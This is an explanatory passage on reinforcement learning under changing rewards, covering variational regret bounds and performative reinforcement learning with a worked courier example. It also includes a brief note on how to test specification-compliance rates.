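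The compliance rates that OpenAI measured for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking don't show which approach is better, because the two models differ in far more than the specification they were trained on. A direct test would score one older model with and without the revised text in its prompt, and a version of the same model retrained on that text. With OpenAI's 596 prompts and compliance near GPT-4o's 72%, each score would have a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points, so the test could detect a difference of more than about 5 points.

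### Rewards that keep changing

If the reward changes repeatedly, a single adaptation isn't enough. Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure the total change V by adding up the shift sizes from each step to the next. (They treat changes in the dynamics in a similar way.) They compare the learner with the best policy that knows all the changes in advance. Over T steps, their algorithm's regret is at most proportional to

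V^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the environment. The average regret per step therefore approaches zero if V grows more slowly than T.

The exponents come from a trade-off about how long to trust old data. Suppose the learner starts afresh every τ steps.

1. Learning costs about √τ in each period. There are T/τ periods, so the total is T/√τ.
2. Within a period, old data become misleading as the reward drifts. This costs at most about τ times the drift in that period, or τV in total.
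3. The two costs are equal when τ = (T/V)^(2/3), and each is then V^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

With a million steps (T) and a total change of 100 (V), the learner should restart about every 460 steps. No algorithm can improve on this dependence on V and T. Earlier bounds used the number of changes instead of their size, so they gave no useful limit when the reward drifted slightly at every step.

The algorithm needs to know V, or an upper limit on it, in advance. The bound also has a large constant. Even with only one state and two actions, at 95% confidence and with a total change of 100, the bound falls below the trivial limit of T only after about 180 billion steps. The result is more useful for showing how regret grows than for predicting its size.

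### Rewards that respond to the policy

A deployed policy may itself change the reward, for example when users of a chatbot or recommendation system adapt to its behaviour. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models rewards and dynamics that depend on both the current policy and the previous environment. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal for the environment that results from deploying it, so developers who retrain on current conditions have no reason to change it.

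Suppose road B always gives a reward of 0.50, and road A gives 0.65 − 0.20x, where x is the share of deliveries that use it. If every delivery uses A, its reward is 0.45, so retraining moves the courier to B. The reward on A then rises to 0.65, so the next retraining moves the courier back. Without regularisation, this cycle never ends. The stable share is x = 0.75, where both roads give 0.50.

Rank and colleagues make convergence possible by subtracting (λ/2) times the sum of squared visit counts from the return, which favours policies that spread their visits. If we apply this penalty to the shares of the two roads, retraining gives

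x_new = 0.5 + (0.15 − 0.20x)/(2λ), limited to between 0 and 1.

With λ = 0.2, a courier who starts at x = 1 moves to 0.375, then 0.69, then 0.53, and settles at 0.58. With λ = 0.05, the courier keeps switching between 0 and 1. In this example, each round of retraining shrinks the distance to the stable share only if λ is above 0.1, so retraining settles only above that value.

A stable policy isn't necessarily the best one. The table compares returns over ten deliveries, after the pay on road A has adjusted to the courier's choices.

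| Share of road A | Return | How it arises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.50 | Alternates with 0 when retraining has no penalty |
| 0 | 5.00 | Alternates with 1 when retraining has no penalty |
| 0.75 | 5.00 | Stable without a penalty |
| 0.58 | 5.19 | Stable with λ = 0.2 |
| 0.375 | 5.28 | Best possible |

Ordinary retraining misses the best share because it treats current pay as fixed and ignores the effect of the courier's choices on it.

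Rank and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the environment responds weakly enough to changes in the policy and λ is large enough. The required λ is proportional to |S|^(5/2)/[(1 − ε)(1 − γ)⁴], where |S| is the number of states and ε, below 1, measures how strongly the environment depends on its previous state. With ten states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, this expression is about 6 million. A penalty of that size would outweigh ordinary rewards almost completely, so the stable policy would mostly spread its visits. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller penalties may work, as in the courier example.

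When users adapt gradually, retraining after every round fits each new policy to conditions that are still changing. One alternative is to keep each policy in place for several rounds before retraining, which needs a smaller penalty if the environment depends only weakly on the current policy. Another method also waits several rounds, but combines data from several of them instead of using only the latest. In simulations by the researchers who proposed it, this method converged faster than the others and found better policies.
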